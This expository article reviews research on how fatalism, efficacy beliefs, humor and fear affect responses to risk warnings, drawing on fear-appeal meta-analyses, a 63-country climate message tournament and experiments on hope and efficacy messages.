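# Humor, fatalism and efficacy in public responses to technological risk

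## What fatalism, efficacy and humor mean in research on risk messages

Research on risk messages examines how people respond to warnings about danger. Since the 1950s, psychologists and communication scholars have shown people leaflets, films and advertisements about smoking, tooth decay or reckless driving, then measured what they thought, intended and did. Later researchers applied the same methods to dangers that nobody can prevent alone, such as climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and, most recently, advanced AI.

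Anyone writing a warning about a technological risk has to choose a tone. A frightening message may prompt readers to call a representative, or it may make them close the page. A hopeful one may encourage them or leave them complacent. A funny one may spread further than either, but the audience may treat it as "just a joke", which researchers call message discounting. All of these predictions are intuitively plausible, so researchers test them with experiments, which rely on a few terms that people conflate in everyday speech.

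### Fatalism and pessimism

Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever one does, while pessimism is the expectation that the outcome will be bad. Suppose one person puts the chance of a disaster at 90 percent if nobody acts and 50 percent if people do, while another puts it at 10 percent either way. The first person is far more pessimistic, but only the second is a fatalist, because a fatalist believes that P(disaster if we do nothing) − P(disaster if we act) is about zero.

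Hayes and Clerk (2021), in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, measured fatalism directly by asking US residents on March 27, 2020 to rate 16 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "There is no effective way to stop covid-19 from spreading." The 851 people in the final sample averaged 2.58, well toward the non-fatalistic end of the scale, but their average was close to the midpoint on a statement that forces beyond their influence controlled the spread.

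Some participants had first read one of two opinion pieces. Both opened with the same paragraph, which called the virus a killer, put the dead at more than 25,000 and predicted many hundreds of thousands more. One then argued that the virus was unstoppable and should run its course. The other argued that social distancing worked, citing China and South Korea, but conceded that it would only provide time to develop a vaccine. Compared with people who read nothing, readers of the first piece scored higher on fatalism (d = 0.17) and readers of the second scored lower (d = −0.22). Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 counts as small. Fatalism thus moved in opposite directions after the same bad news, but the two pieces also weighed the downsides of distancing differently, so the experiment cannot show that any single sentence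 caused the change.

The more fatalistic people in this survey reported more depression but less fear and insecurity. Hayes and Clerk suggest that letting go of an outcome ends the strain of trying to control it. People can also reason their way to fatalism by judging a risk so high that a precaution is no longer worthwhile. Economists call this rational fatalism.

### Three kinds of efficacy

Someone who is not a fatalist believes that action can affect outcomes. Researchers divide that belief into types according to which step between action and outcome it concerns.

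Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out a recommended action. A computer user has it if she is confident that she can choose a secure password and remember to log out.

Response efficacy is the belief that a recommended action or policy would reduce the danger. A patient has it if he thinks a tetanus shot will prevent tetanus.

Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can bring about a result. A citizen has it if she thinks that many countries could limit global warming by cutting emissions together.

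A person can easily hold one of these beliefs without the other. A voter may be certain that he can sign a petition but also certain that it will change nothing, which gives him high self-efficacy and low response efficacy. The fatalism scale of Hayes and Clerk mixes statements of both sorts ("I have the ability to make decisions that will reduce the spread" alongside one on whether social distancing is a good way to fight the virus). A high score therefore shows that a person doesn't think her actions will affect the outcome, but not whether she doubts her ability to act or the effectiveness of the action.

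### The extended parallel process model

The extended parallel process model is a leading theory of why fear appeals (messages that try to persuade by describing a threat) sometimes work and sometimes fail. The communication scholar Kim Witte published it in 1992, building on the psychologist Howard Leventhal's earlier distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. The diagram in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* shows a message going through two appraisals.

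The reader first appraises the threat by judging how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (susceptibility). If she perceives no threat, she stops there and does not respond. If she perceives one, she then appraises efficacy by judging whether the recommended action would work and whether she could carry it out.

According to the National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020), people's response to a risk message depends on whether their efficacy beliefs exceed their sense of threat. When they do, people follow the protective advice, which the model calls danger control. When the sense of threat is greater, people try to manage the fear itself, which the model calls fear control. A person in fear control may be as frightened as someone who takes the advice, but may avoid the subject, deny the risk or disparage the message.

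Researchers can calculate the balance between threat and efficacy by adding up a person's threat ratings, adding up her efficacy ratings, and subtracting the threat total from the efficacy total, according to a University of Pittsburgh lecture. The sample questionnaire in *Examples of items from Dr. Kim Witte* (Witte, 2010) uses skin cancer as the threat and sunscreen and protective clothing as the recommended responses, with ratings from 1 to 7. Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, read the same leaflet and then answer a version with three questions on each belief. Both rate their fear at 6.

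| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 |
| Susceptibility | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |
| **Threat score** | **33** | **33** |
| Response efficacy | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |
| Self-efficacy | 7 + 6 + 6 = 19 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| **Efficacy score** | **37** | **22** |
| **Efficacy minus threat** | **+4** | **−11** |

Anna's positive value places her in danger control, and the model predicts that she will buy the sunscreen. A communicator could even emphasize the threat a little more when addressing her, as long as the message included the advice. Ben mostly believes that sunscreen works but doubts that he will keep reapplying it every two hours. His negative value places him in fear control. More pictures of melanoma would only frighten him further, so under the scoring rule he should receive messages about efficacy alone.

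Subtracting threat from efficacy hides how much threat a reader perceives, although the theory depends on it. A third reader with a threat score of 10 and an efficacy score of 14 would also score +4, but she perceives hardly any threat, so the model predicts that she would do nothing. Because the calculation also adds the two kinds of efficacy together, someone who is very confident that she can perform a useless action can appear ready to act.

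Most people already rate the severity of a danger like nuclear war near the top of any scale, so efficacy is the belief that a message can still change. The recommended action is usually political and its success depends on what other people do, but Witte's diagram has no entry for collective efficacy. Scharks (2016), in *Threatening Messages in Climate Change Communication*, added it when he applied the model to climate advertisements. He found that a collective efficacy message lowered support for climate policy among right-leaning Americans, which suggests that an appeal to act together does not reassure people who dislike the proposed action. In another of his experiments, right-leaning respondents who saw threatening climate ads showed reactance, the anger and counterargument people produce when they feel someone is trying to limit their freedom. Those who reacted this way supported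 climate policy less than people who had seen a control ad.

### What the pooled experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals at the time. It statistically pooled results from 127 articles, covering 248 independent samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a group that received a more frightening message with a group that received a milder one or none. The average effect on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behavior was d = 0.29, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. This means the average person in the frightened group ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

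Fear appeals that included an efficacy statement had larger effects (d = 0.43, from 92 samples) than those without one (d = 0.21, from 154 samples). Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behavior or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired. They also found no gain from raising fear from moderate to high, but that comparison used only 21 samples. Its estimate was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

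Critics think this picture is too optimistic. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behavior only when threat was high (d = 0.71). Peters and colleagues concluded that communicators should use threat only after a pilot study has shown that their intervention raises efficacy. Kok, Peters and others criticized fear appeals again in 2018, arguing that they work only in very rare cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published commentaries on that argument and notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

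Part of the disagreement is about what "low efficacy" means. Tannenbaum and colleagues coded whether a message contained an efficacy statement. People who read a message without one can still feel confident, because they rely on what they already believe, such as that brushing prevents tooth decay. The critics' claim is about people whose efficacy is actually low, and some of the experiments in the larger pool support it. In one by Wong and Cappella, a stronger threat greatly increased smokers' intentions to quit under high efficacy (d = 0.81) but had almost no effect under low efficacy (d = −0.01), with almost 280 people in each comparison. Other experiments do not support the claim. When Wurtele and Maddux urged women to exercise, the threat had its largest effect in the group that received no efficacy message (d = 1.42), though each comparison involved only 40 people.

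This matters a good deal for unfamiliar dangers, because average results from health campaigns come from audiences that mostly knew what to do and believed it would work. A writer warning about AI cannot assume either about readers.

More recently, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) examined which kind of efficacy statement makes fear appeals more effective. Their meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and counted only intentions and behavior, not attitudes. The overall effect, d = 0.31, was close to the earlier one. Fear appeals that said the recommended action worked (response efficacy) had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that didn't. Statements that the audience was able to perform the action (self-efficacy) made no detectable difference (0.29 with them, 0.31 without). In 19 comparisons from experiments that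 deliberately varied efficacy information within frightening messages, adding response efficacy alone raised intentions and behavior by 0.73, and adding both kinds raised them by 0.81, a difference well within chance.

Bigsby and Albarracín advise always including response efficacy information. Their finding about self-efficacy is less certain than it looks, since only one of the 84 manuscripts varied self-efficacy information on its own, and they acknowledge that the self-efficacy wordings may have been weaker. The analysis is also not an independent check on its predecessor, because Albarracín worked on both and the later sample includes more than half of the earlier one.

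The studies in both meta-analyses are also overwhelmingly about health. Bigsby and Albarracín included 11 comparisons on environmental and social topics, with an average effect of just 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues included 13 samples in a similar category, with an average effect of 0.24 and an interval that begins at 0.02. These meta-analyses provide very little evidence about dangers that people face as citizens rather than as patients.

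### How a joke works

There are several competing theories of why things are funny. Relief theories explain laughter as a release of tension, and superiority theories explain it as pleasure in feeling superior to someone. Studies of humor in science communication mostly use incongruity theory, which describes what happens in the listener's mind.

According to this theory, a joke sets up an expectation and then breaks it. The listener notices that something does not fit, looks for an interpretation that makes it fit, and is amused on finding one. In one knock-knock joke, the caller gives the name "Lettuce," which makes no sense for a visitor. The punch line is "Lettuce in, it's cold out here," and the listener resolves the incongruity by hearing "let us in." Without a resolution, the listener is only puzzled. The violation also has to feel harmless, which is harder to achieve in a joke about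 mass death, because some listeners will resolve the incongruity and still find the joke uncomfortable.

Mirth is the feeling of amusement that a joke produces. Researchers measure it by asking people how funny, amusing or entertaining they found a message. They prefer this to counting laughs because people often enjoy a joke in silence, especially when alone in front of a screen.

Humor might make a warning more persuasive in two ways. Working out a joke takes attention, which leaves less capacity for arguing back, and people tend to like those who amuse them. But a joke that falls flat can backfire and make the whole message seem less legitimate. Yoon and Tinkham combined humor and threat in advertisements, in an experiment pooled with others by Tannenbaum and colleagues. Among people classed as low in "past threat," a stronger threat made funny ads more persuasive (d = 0.60) and tended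 to make serious ads less persuasive (d = −0.28). Among people classed as high, a stronger threat made funny ads less persuasive (d = −0.58) and serious ads more persuasive (d = 0.62). Each estimate comes from 48 people and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the pattern is suggestive at best, but it gives a reason to doubt that humor affects everyone the same way.

### The ladder of outcomes

Experiments measure different outcomes, so whether a message worked depends on which outcome is measured. It helps to rank the outcomes roughly by how much they require of the audience, from least to most.

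1. Attention: people notice the message, stay with it and remember it.
2. Risk perception: they judge the danger more likely or more serious, or worry about it more.
3. Sharing: they pass the message on or talk about it.
4. Policy support: they tell a survey that they favor a law or other public measure.
5. Stated intention: they say that they will do something themselves.
6. Costly behavior: they spend time, money or comfort on it, for instance by donating, calling a representative or staying home.

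Fatalism, efficacy beliefs and mirth are states of mind, not rungs. They may explain why a message had an effect on one rung but not on another.

A message's effect can shrink between attitudes and intentions, and again between intentions and behavior, because these outcomes are only loosely linked. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, cites a correlation of 0.64 between attitudes and intentions. Suppose a message shifts an attitude by 0.30 standard deviations and works only through that attitude. Even on the generous assumption that the whole correlation is causal, intentions shift by 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.19. If the link between intentions and behavior is equally strong, behavior shifts by 0.12. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, an experimenter needs about 175 people per group for the attitude and about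 1,000 per group for the behavior. Many studies that report a change in attitudes were therefore too small to reliably detect the corresponding change in behavior.

In the vaccination review, too, fear appeals had stronger effects on how people processed information and on their attitudes than on intentions or uptake. Only one of the 54 articles measured behavior. In it, Sato and Takasaki found no difference in tetanus vaccination between people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal and people who saw one without. Among the messages that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, those that stressed only the severity of a threat changed attitudes and intentions, but the interval for behavior ran from −0.08 to 0.42, which includes zero.

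Costs and circumstances also affect whether people act. A person can be fully persuaded but have no money to give or not know whom to call. People may also take a later step without an earlier one. For example, someone may share a cartoon because it is funny, without changing how she sees the risk.

The fatalistic COVID-19 essay raised fatalism but did not change support for distancing and lockdowns (d = 0.00), whereas the optimistic essay raised that support by 0.21. Fatalism and support had a correlation of −0.78 across the whole sample, so one would expect the fatalistic essay to lower support by about 0.13. With about 280 readers in each group, the margin of error is about 0.17 either way, so the study may not have detected a drop of 0.13.

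Bigsby and Albarracín justify combining intentions with behavior by citing a review by Daniel O'Keefe, who compared 13 kinds of message variation across 29 meta-analyses and concluded that their relative persuasiveness does not depend on which persuasive outcome is measured. On that evidence, a message that beats its rival on attitudes will usually beat it on behavior too, though by less. But because O'Keefe's result concerns only persuasive outcomes, it does not justify inferring from views, laughs or shares, the figures a campaign can collect most cheaply, that a message has changed anyone's mind.

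## Doom messages in a 63-country climate experiment

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 messages on the same four outcomes among 59,440 participants in 63 countries. That is more than twice as many people as in all the fear appeal studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled. In this design, which they call an intervention tournament, behavioral scientists submitted 36 proposals and the organizers narrowed these to 11. Each participant saw one randomly chosen message, except for a control group, which read a passage from Charles Dickens's novel *Great Expectations*.

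### What participants read and did

One of the 11 interventions was a doom message. People in this group first rated how hopeful, anxious, scared or helpless they felt about climate change. They then read an illustrated text warning that the climate was changing much faster than scientists had thought, and that readers who worried mainly about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible." Afterwards they rated their emotions again.

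Some of the rival messages were frightening too. One, meant to make climate change feel less distant, described recent disasters in the participants' region. Americans, for example, read about Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Participants then wrote about how climate change would affect their family and community. Others were gentler. One group wrote a letter for a small child to read as an adult in 2055, about what they had done and still wanted to do to keep the planet habitable. Another group read about successful collective action, such as the restoration of the ozone layer.

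Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies on scales from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a post on social media. Every group saw the same post, which was not a doom message. It suggested that cutting meat and dairy from two of three daily meals could lower food-related emissions by 60 percent, and called this an easy way to fight climate change.

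The last outcome was a task that required effort. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to mark those whose first digit was even and second digit was odd, such as 27. The researchers paid a charity to plant one tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight trees. Participants could stop at any time without penalty.

### The best result on each outcome

| Outcome | Best message | Gain over the control group | After the doom text |
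|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) | No effect |
| Policy support (0 to 100) | Letter to a future adult | 2.6 (2.0 to 3.2) | No effect on average |
| Willingness to share the post (yes or no) | Doom text | 12.1% (9.8 to 14.6) | Largest gain |
| Trees planted (0 to 8) | None | None | Fewer trees |

The ranges are 94 percent credible intervals, which have a 94 percent chance of containing the true value. The gains in belief and policy support are points on the 100-point scales, not relative changes. Both are small, with d = 0.09 for belief and d = 0.13 for policy support, based on standard deviations of roughly 24 and 20 points. The pooled effect in the fear appeal studies was d = 0.29.

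The sharing result is harder to interpret because "12.1% more sharing" could mean an increase of 12.1 percentage points or of 12.1 percent relative to the control group. From a starting level of 55 percent, the first would raise sharing to about 67 percent and the second to about 62 percent. The width of the interval suggests percentage points. A third of the participants did not use social media, which leaves about 3,300 people per group. With groups of that size, chance alone gives a margin of about 2.3 percentage points either way, close to the published margin of 2.4.

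Vlasceanu and colleagues report that the doom text reduced tree planting, but their article does not give the size of the drop. Their chart of changes in planting runs from one tree fewer to one tree more, so the average loss was less than one tree out of eight. It was probably more than about 0.13 trees, since a smaller difference would be hard to tell from chance with 5,000 people per group.

### Believers, skeptics and countries

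Average belief in climate change was 85.7 out of 100, so the overall results mostly describe people who accepted the problem before they read any message. The researchers therefore estimated each message's effect at different levels of initial belief, classing people below 35 as skeptics and people above 65 as believers. Nobody had answered the belief questions beforehand, so the researchers inferred initial belief from later answers.

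The doom text made even skeptics more willing to share the post, but it lowered support for climate policy among people whose initial belief was between 0 and about 65. The letter to a future adult raised policy support at nearly every level of initial belief, while most other messages did little to raise it among skeptics. The text on successful collective action, the closest in the tournament to a message about collective efficacy, increased belief among skeptics but raised policy support only among people who already believed at least moderately. More than half of the messages reduced tree planting at every level of belief.

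Belief varied little between countries, but willingness to share the post varied widely: 17.6 percent of social media users in Latvia were willing, compared with 93.3 percent in Kenya. The messages' effects also seemed to vary by country. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Gloom and doom warnings about climate change do not work* (2024), the letter raised policy support by 5 to 10 percent in Nigeria, Russia, Ghana, Brazil and the United States but did little in India, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. A statement that 99 percent of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised policy support by 9 percent in Romania and lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. The policy support figures are percentage changes relative to the control group, so 9 percent in Romania is around 6 or 7 points on the scale.

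Most of these national results are also too uncertain to guide a campaign. Romania contributed 411 participants, or about 34 per message, which gives a margin of error of more than 9 points. The Canadian drop is within the margin of error as well. In Norway every message reduced willingness to share, which Norwegian SciTech News contrasts with the global pattern. But all 11 Norwegian comparisons rely on the same control group of perhaps 55 social media users. If that group was unusually keen to share, every message would appear to reduce sharing. The American result for the letter is more reliable because the United States supplied almost 8,000 participants.

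### Does doom stop action?

In the tournament, readers of the doom message agreed to share a tip about eating less meat, not the message itself. The experiment also did not test whether a frightening text spreads further than a calm one. People often summarize the result as doom getting shared but stopping action, and the first half of that summary is already a little inaccurate.

The second half depends entirely on the tree-planting task. Several of the researchers suggested in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action* that the result arose because individual acts may seem futile against such large stakes. The text would then have lowered response efficacy. This is plausible and fits the extended parallel process model, but none of the four outcomes measured whether participants thought planting trees would help.

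Time is a simpler explanation, which Vlasceanu and colleagues raise themselves. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest. The control group could move on from Dickens after ten seconds, whereas doom readers had to read a long text and complete two rounds of emotion ratings before reaching a tedious task at the end of a 15-minute survey. The letter to a future adult also reduced planting, as did a flier inviting people to join fellow citizens in cutting emissions, which was followed by 15 questions. Neither dwells on catastrophe, so a sense of futility is unlikely to explain those declines. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five of the shorter messages increased planting, although some of the negative effects remained. The adjustment is imperfect because slow readers may differ from fast readers in other ways.

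A third possibility is that people who had just agreed to share a post felt they had done their part. In every group, though, participants who were willing to share also planted more trees. This doesn't rule out the explanation, since enthusiastic people may do more of both.

Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, came closer to separating effort from time. Tournament participants in six countries, who had each seen one of the same 11 messages or the control text, did an additional task. On each trial, they chose between resting for ten seconds to earn a small donation and rapidly clicking boxes for ten seconds to earn a larger one. Half of the donations went to a climate charity and half to a charity that provides food, so the researchers could tell whether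 a message increased willingness to work for the climate in particular.

Two messages consistently increased effort for the climate. One presented climate action as patriotic, and the other was the message about disasters close to home, which had reduced tree planting in the main experiment. A vivid account of climate damage can therefore increase effort when the effort takes no extra time. The doom text did not consistently increase effort. The final sample of 3,055 was only about half of the eligible people who reached the task, because the researchers excluded those who misunderstood it or missed many trials.

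The tree task was also better at revealing harm than benefit. In the control group, 53 percent of participants completed all eight pages, and a message could lower such people's scores but not raise them. The number of trees planted also had little to do with politics. In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed data from 51,224 of the participants. Liberals in the control group believed in climate change more than conservatives (d = 0.35) and supported climate policy more (d = 0.27), yet planted practically the same number of trees (5.02 against 5.09). People may have completed the pages because they cared about forests, or just because they were conscientious.

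The tournament did not measure collective or political action, which is its most important omission because the danger requires laws and treaties. Participants had no chance to sign a petition, join a group or write to a representative, and Vlasceanu and colleagues list activism and civic participation as subjects for future work. A reader who decides that planting a few trees is pointless might give up or might conclude that only governments can solve the problem, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these responses. Average policy support did not fall after the doom text, which counts somewhat against general resignation, but support was already high at 72 out of 100 across the whole sample. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that reading one alarming text once made people more willing to share a post and slightly less willing to do a tedious individual task afterwards.

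### Fear and dread among British participants

If doom messages sometimes discourage people, it may be because of which emotion they produce. In *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied 418 British participants from the tournament, who had rated how strongly they felt ten emotions from 0 to 100. With the other emotions held constant, people who reported more fear supported climate policy more (β = 0.20), and people who reported more dread supported it less (β = −0.24), where β is the strength of the association in standard deviations. On the tournament's 100-point scale, ten extra points of fear went with 1.2 points more policy support, and ten extra points of dread with 1.6 points less. The ten emotions together did not significantly predict tree planting.

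Gradidge and colleagues suggest that dread is a more intense form of fear that triggers defensiveness instead of motivation. They acknowledge that their study is correlational, which is a serious problem because participants rated their emotions at the end, after reading one of the 12 texts, answering the policy questions and facing the tree task. Supporting a policy that their government neglects could make people fearful, rather than fear leading them to support it. Political views or temperament could also affect both fear and policy support, but the analysis adjusted only for gender, not for these factors or for which message each person had read.

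Participants also reported how they felt at that moment, not how they felt about climate change, so their feelings could have had another cause. Fear and dread tend to occur together, so the two coefficients describe the less common case in which one is high and the other is not. For a person ten points higher on both, the predicted difference in policy support is only −0.3. Testing ten emotions against three outcomes gave 30 results, and three were significant, when one or two should be by chance.

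Which emotion predicts policy support also depends on what else the statistical model includes. *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition*, an earlier survey analysis, found that worry was the strongest predictor of support for climate policy. Fear was not associated with greater support once the analysis included the other emotions. To separate the effects of fear and dread, an experiment would have to randomly assign people to messages that raise one without the other, and it's not clear that anyone knows how to write such messages.

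### Letters from the future

The tournament's best message for policy support asked people to write to someone who would live with the consequences, and was neither frightening nor particularly hopeful. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on 1,654 American parents. One group read a factual report on two versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one with little action. A second group read about both futures in AI-written letters from a stranger living in 2050. A third group read letters that appeared to come from their own child and used the child's name, age and location.

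Both kinds of letter increased empathy with people living in 2050, by 0.63 points when the letter was supposedly from a stranger and 0.54 when it was supposedly from the parent's child. Policy support hardly changed (−0.01 and −0.05 on a scale from 1 to 7). Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity. Those who read a letter were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to do so, but this difference could be due to chance.

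This weakens the case for emotional letters in general, but it doesn't refute the tournament's result. A gain of 2.6 points out of 100 is equivalent to about 0.16 on a scale from 1 to 7. The 95 percent interval for the stranger's letters reaches 0.18, so a 0.16 effect remains possible, while the interval for the child's letters reaches only 0.14. The letters also had to outperform a stronger control, because the control group read about climate change instead of a Victorian novel. The main analysis included only the 68 percent of eligible parents who had opened both scenarios. Fewer letter readers than report readers met that condition, so the groups may have differed in more than what they read.

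The parents also read letters, whereas the tournament's participants wrote them. People who have just written down what they have done for the planet, and what they still intend to do, may want their next answers to be consistent with what they wrote. If so, policy support rose because participants had made a small commitment, and even a moving letter from someone else cannot reproduce that effect.

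The letters had one unwelcome effect. Parents who read the stranger's letters rated the good future 0.42 points less likely on a seven-point scale than parents who read the report, and those who read the child's letters rated it 0.30 points less likely. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis and treat it with caution. The question described the good future as one in which most of the public supports the climate policy, so these parents had become more pessimistic about what other people would choose, but not necessarily more fatalistic about what that choice could achieve.

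## Hope, doubt and efficacy in climate messages

An obvious way to improve a doom message like the one in the 63-country experiment is to add hope or information about what people can do, which it leaves out. Whether this helps seems to depend on what people are hopeful about. Expecting voters to force governments to cut emissions gives someone a reason to vote, unlike expecting the planet to recover by itself.

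### Four kinds of hope and doubt

Researchers studied these beliefs with two 2013 national surveys run by climate communication programs at Yale and George Mason University. In April, they asked 674 Americans who believed global warming was happening what, if anything, made them hopeful that it could be reduced, and what, if anything, made them doubtful. Roughly a third skipped each question. Among the answers about hope, 17 percent amounted to "nothing," 16 percent mentioned people making an effort and 15 percent mentioned growing awareness. Doubts were mostly about other people. A quarter of the answers concerned apathy or competing priorities and 18 percent concerned greed, while only 6 percent were about it already being too late.

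The researchers turned these answers into statements, and in December 1,310 people rated how strongly they agreed with each. The ratings formed four groups.

| Belief | Meaning | Typical wording | Policy support (β) | Political action (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | People can and will reduce the problem | "Humanity will rise to the occasion" | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| False hope | There is no need to worry, because something else will fix it | "nature will take care of it" | −0.25 | −0.23 |
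| Constructive doubt | People may not do enough | "unwilling to take individual action" | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Fatalistic doubt | Nothing people do can solve it | "already too late to do anything" | −0.25 | −0.29 |

Each β controls for the other three beliefs. Policy support covered six measures, such as regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Political action covered 14 activities, such as signing a petition or writing to officials. Participants rated how likely they would be to do each activity if someone they liked and respected asked them to.

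False hope is a form of fatalism, even though it isn't pessimistic. People who trust nature to fix the climate think disaster is unlikely whether or not anyone acts, so they see no more point in acting than people who think disaster is certain. People who held one of these beliefs also tended to hold the other (r = 0.64). Constructive doubt, which is pessimistic but allows that action could matter, was associated with slightly more engagement.

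Hope can also be more strongly linked to willingness to act when people have doubts. Among people with average constructive doubt, one standard deviation more constructive hope was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more willingness to act politically. The estimates imply a link of about 0.27 for people one standard deviation above average in doubt and about 0.03 for people one standard deviation below. The people most willing to act thought that humanity could solve the problem but was not yet doing enough.

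Surveys cannot show that these beliefs caused anything, since people who join a campaign may become hopeful because of the others they meet there. One statement on the fatalistic doubt scale was that humans can't affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature." Someone who thinks warming is natural would agree with this and oppose carbon rules without having lost hope. The December survey excluded only people who were very or extremely sure that warming wasn't happening, so milder skeptics took part, and some of the negative association probably reflects skepticism rather than despair.

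### Good news about emissions

In 2014, global carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) examined whether news of this kind would motivate people. In a preliminary study of 574 people, negative emotions were strongly related to the motivation to reduce emissions and to feelings of efficacy, while hope was only weakly related to either. In the experiment that followed, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions.

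Readers of the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves and felt less distress than readers of the pessimistic one, so the optimistic message motivated them less. It also did not raise efficacy, which could have made up for the weaker motivation. The extended parallel process model predicts this outcome, because a person who perceives less threat and no more efficacy has less reason to respond.

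Hornsey and Fielding call the effect complacency, but they compared good news with bad news, which allows two interpretations. Suppose motivation averages 4 on some scale after the neutral message. If it averages 4 after good news and 5 after bad news, then good news is harmless and bad news motivates. If it averages 3 after good news and 4 after bad news, then good news makes people complacent. The difference between good and bad news is one point in both cases. The experiment was also fairly small. With about 144 people per message, it could reliably detect only rises in efficacy of at least a third of a standard deviation.

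### Telling people that they can act and that action works

News about emissions is not the same as information about what a citizen can do. Feldman and Hart (2015), in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, tested such information in June 2014, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had just proposed cutting carbon pollution from power plants by 30 percent. They assigned 425 adults to read one of four news articles. The control article described only the expected damage from climate change. The other three added the EPA's proposal and one of these paragraphs:

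- Self-efficacy: sending the agency a comment was easy, and many Americans were doing it. (Political scientists call the belief that one can take part in politics internal efficacy.)
- Government responsiveness: the agency had a record of taking comments into account. (Political scientists call the belief that officials listen external efficacy.)
- Response efficacy: the plan would help slow warming and sea level rise, and China and India might follow.

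All three paragraphs increased hope. On a scale from 1 to 7, hope averaged 3.23 after the control article, 3.81 after the self-efficacy version, 3.99 after the responsiveness version and 4.24 after the response efficacy version. The response efficacy version's gain over the control was about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a single paragraph. Only that version increased hope among conservatives.

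Yet none of the articles had an overall effect on people's intentions to protest, donate, volunteer, sign a petition or contact officials, or on whether they wanted a link to the EPA's comment page. Feldman and Hart offer an explanation based on indirect effects. An indirect effect is a message's effect on an emotion multiplied by the association between that emotion and the outcome. Hope and fear were both associated with stronger intentions to act, but among moderates the efficacy paragraphs increased hope and reduced fear. For the response efficacy version, the indirect effects on moderates' intentions were +0.29 points through hope and −0.22 points through fear, which nearly cancel out.

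The experiment randomized which article people read but not how they felt, so this explanation assumes that hope and fear cause people to act. The control article was also 120 words long, compared with about 370 for the others, and did not mention the EPA's plan. Some of the extra hope may have come from learning that the government had a plan at all.

Hart and Feldman then ran a larger experiment, with 1,426 adults, for *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* (2016). It measured efficacy beliefs directly and included discouraging messages. One group read nothing. Six others read an article about the damage from climate change, with a paragraph that either encouraged or discouraged one of the same three beliefs. The discouraging versions said that people found it hard to take political action, that the government ignored them, or that its policies were unlikely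 to work.

Only two of the six articles clearly changed the belief they addressed. The encouraging self-efficacy article raised self-efficacy from 4.51 to 4.87 on a seven-point scale, and the article about an unresponsive government lowered perceived responsiveness from 3.35 to 3.02. Response efficacy averaged 4.83 after the encouraging article and 4.54 after the discouraging one, compared with 4.74 in the group that read nothing, and both differences could be due to chance.

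All three beliefs were associated with stronger intentions to act politically, response efficacy most strongly. Each additional point of response efficacy was associated with 0.37 points more intention, compared with 0.28 for self-efficacy. But a strong association is little help to a campaign if its messages can't change the belief. Even the article that succeeded in raising self-efficacy, by 0.31 points, had an indirect effect on intention through that belief of only 0.09 points out of seven (0.31 × 0.28).

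There is no sign that the discouraging articles made people give up, either. The direct and indirect effects that Hart and Feldman report add up to an estimated 0.1 to 0.2 points more intention after each discouraging article than after reading nothing. The margin of error is around 0.3, so the true effects may be zero. Every article also described heat waves and floods, which may have offset the discouragement.

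These results differ from those of the health experiments that Bigsby and Albarracín pooled, in which response efficacy information strengthened fear appeals and self-efficacy information made no detectable difference. A likely reason is that readers can easily accept a doctor's word that a vaccine works, whereas many Americans already have firm opinions about a carbon tax. Few researchers have published tests of climate efficacy messages, and some suspect that others have left unsuccessful tests unpublished.

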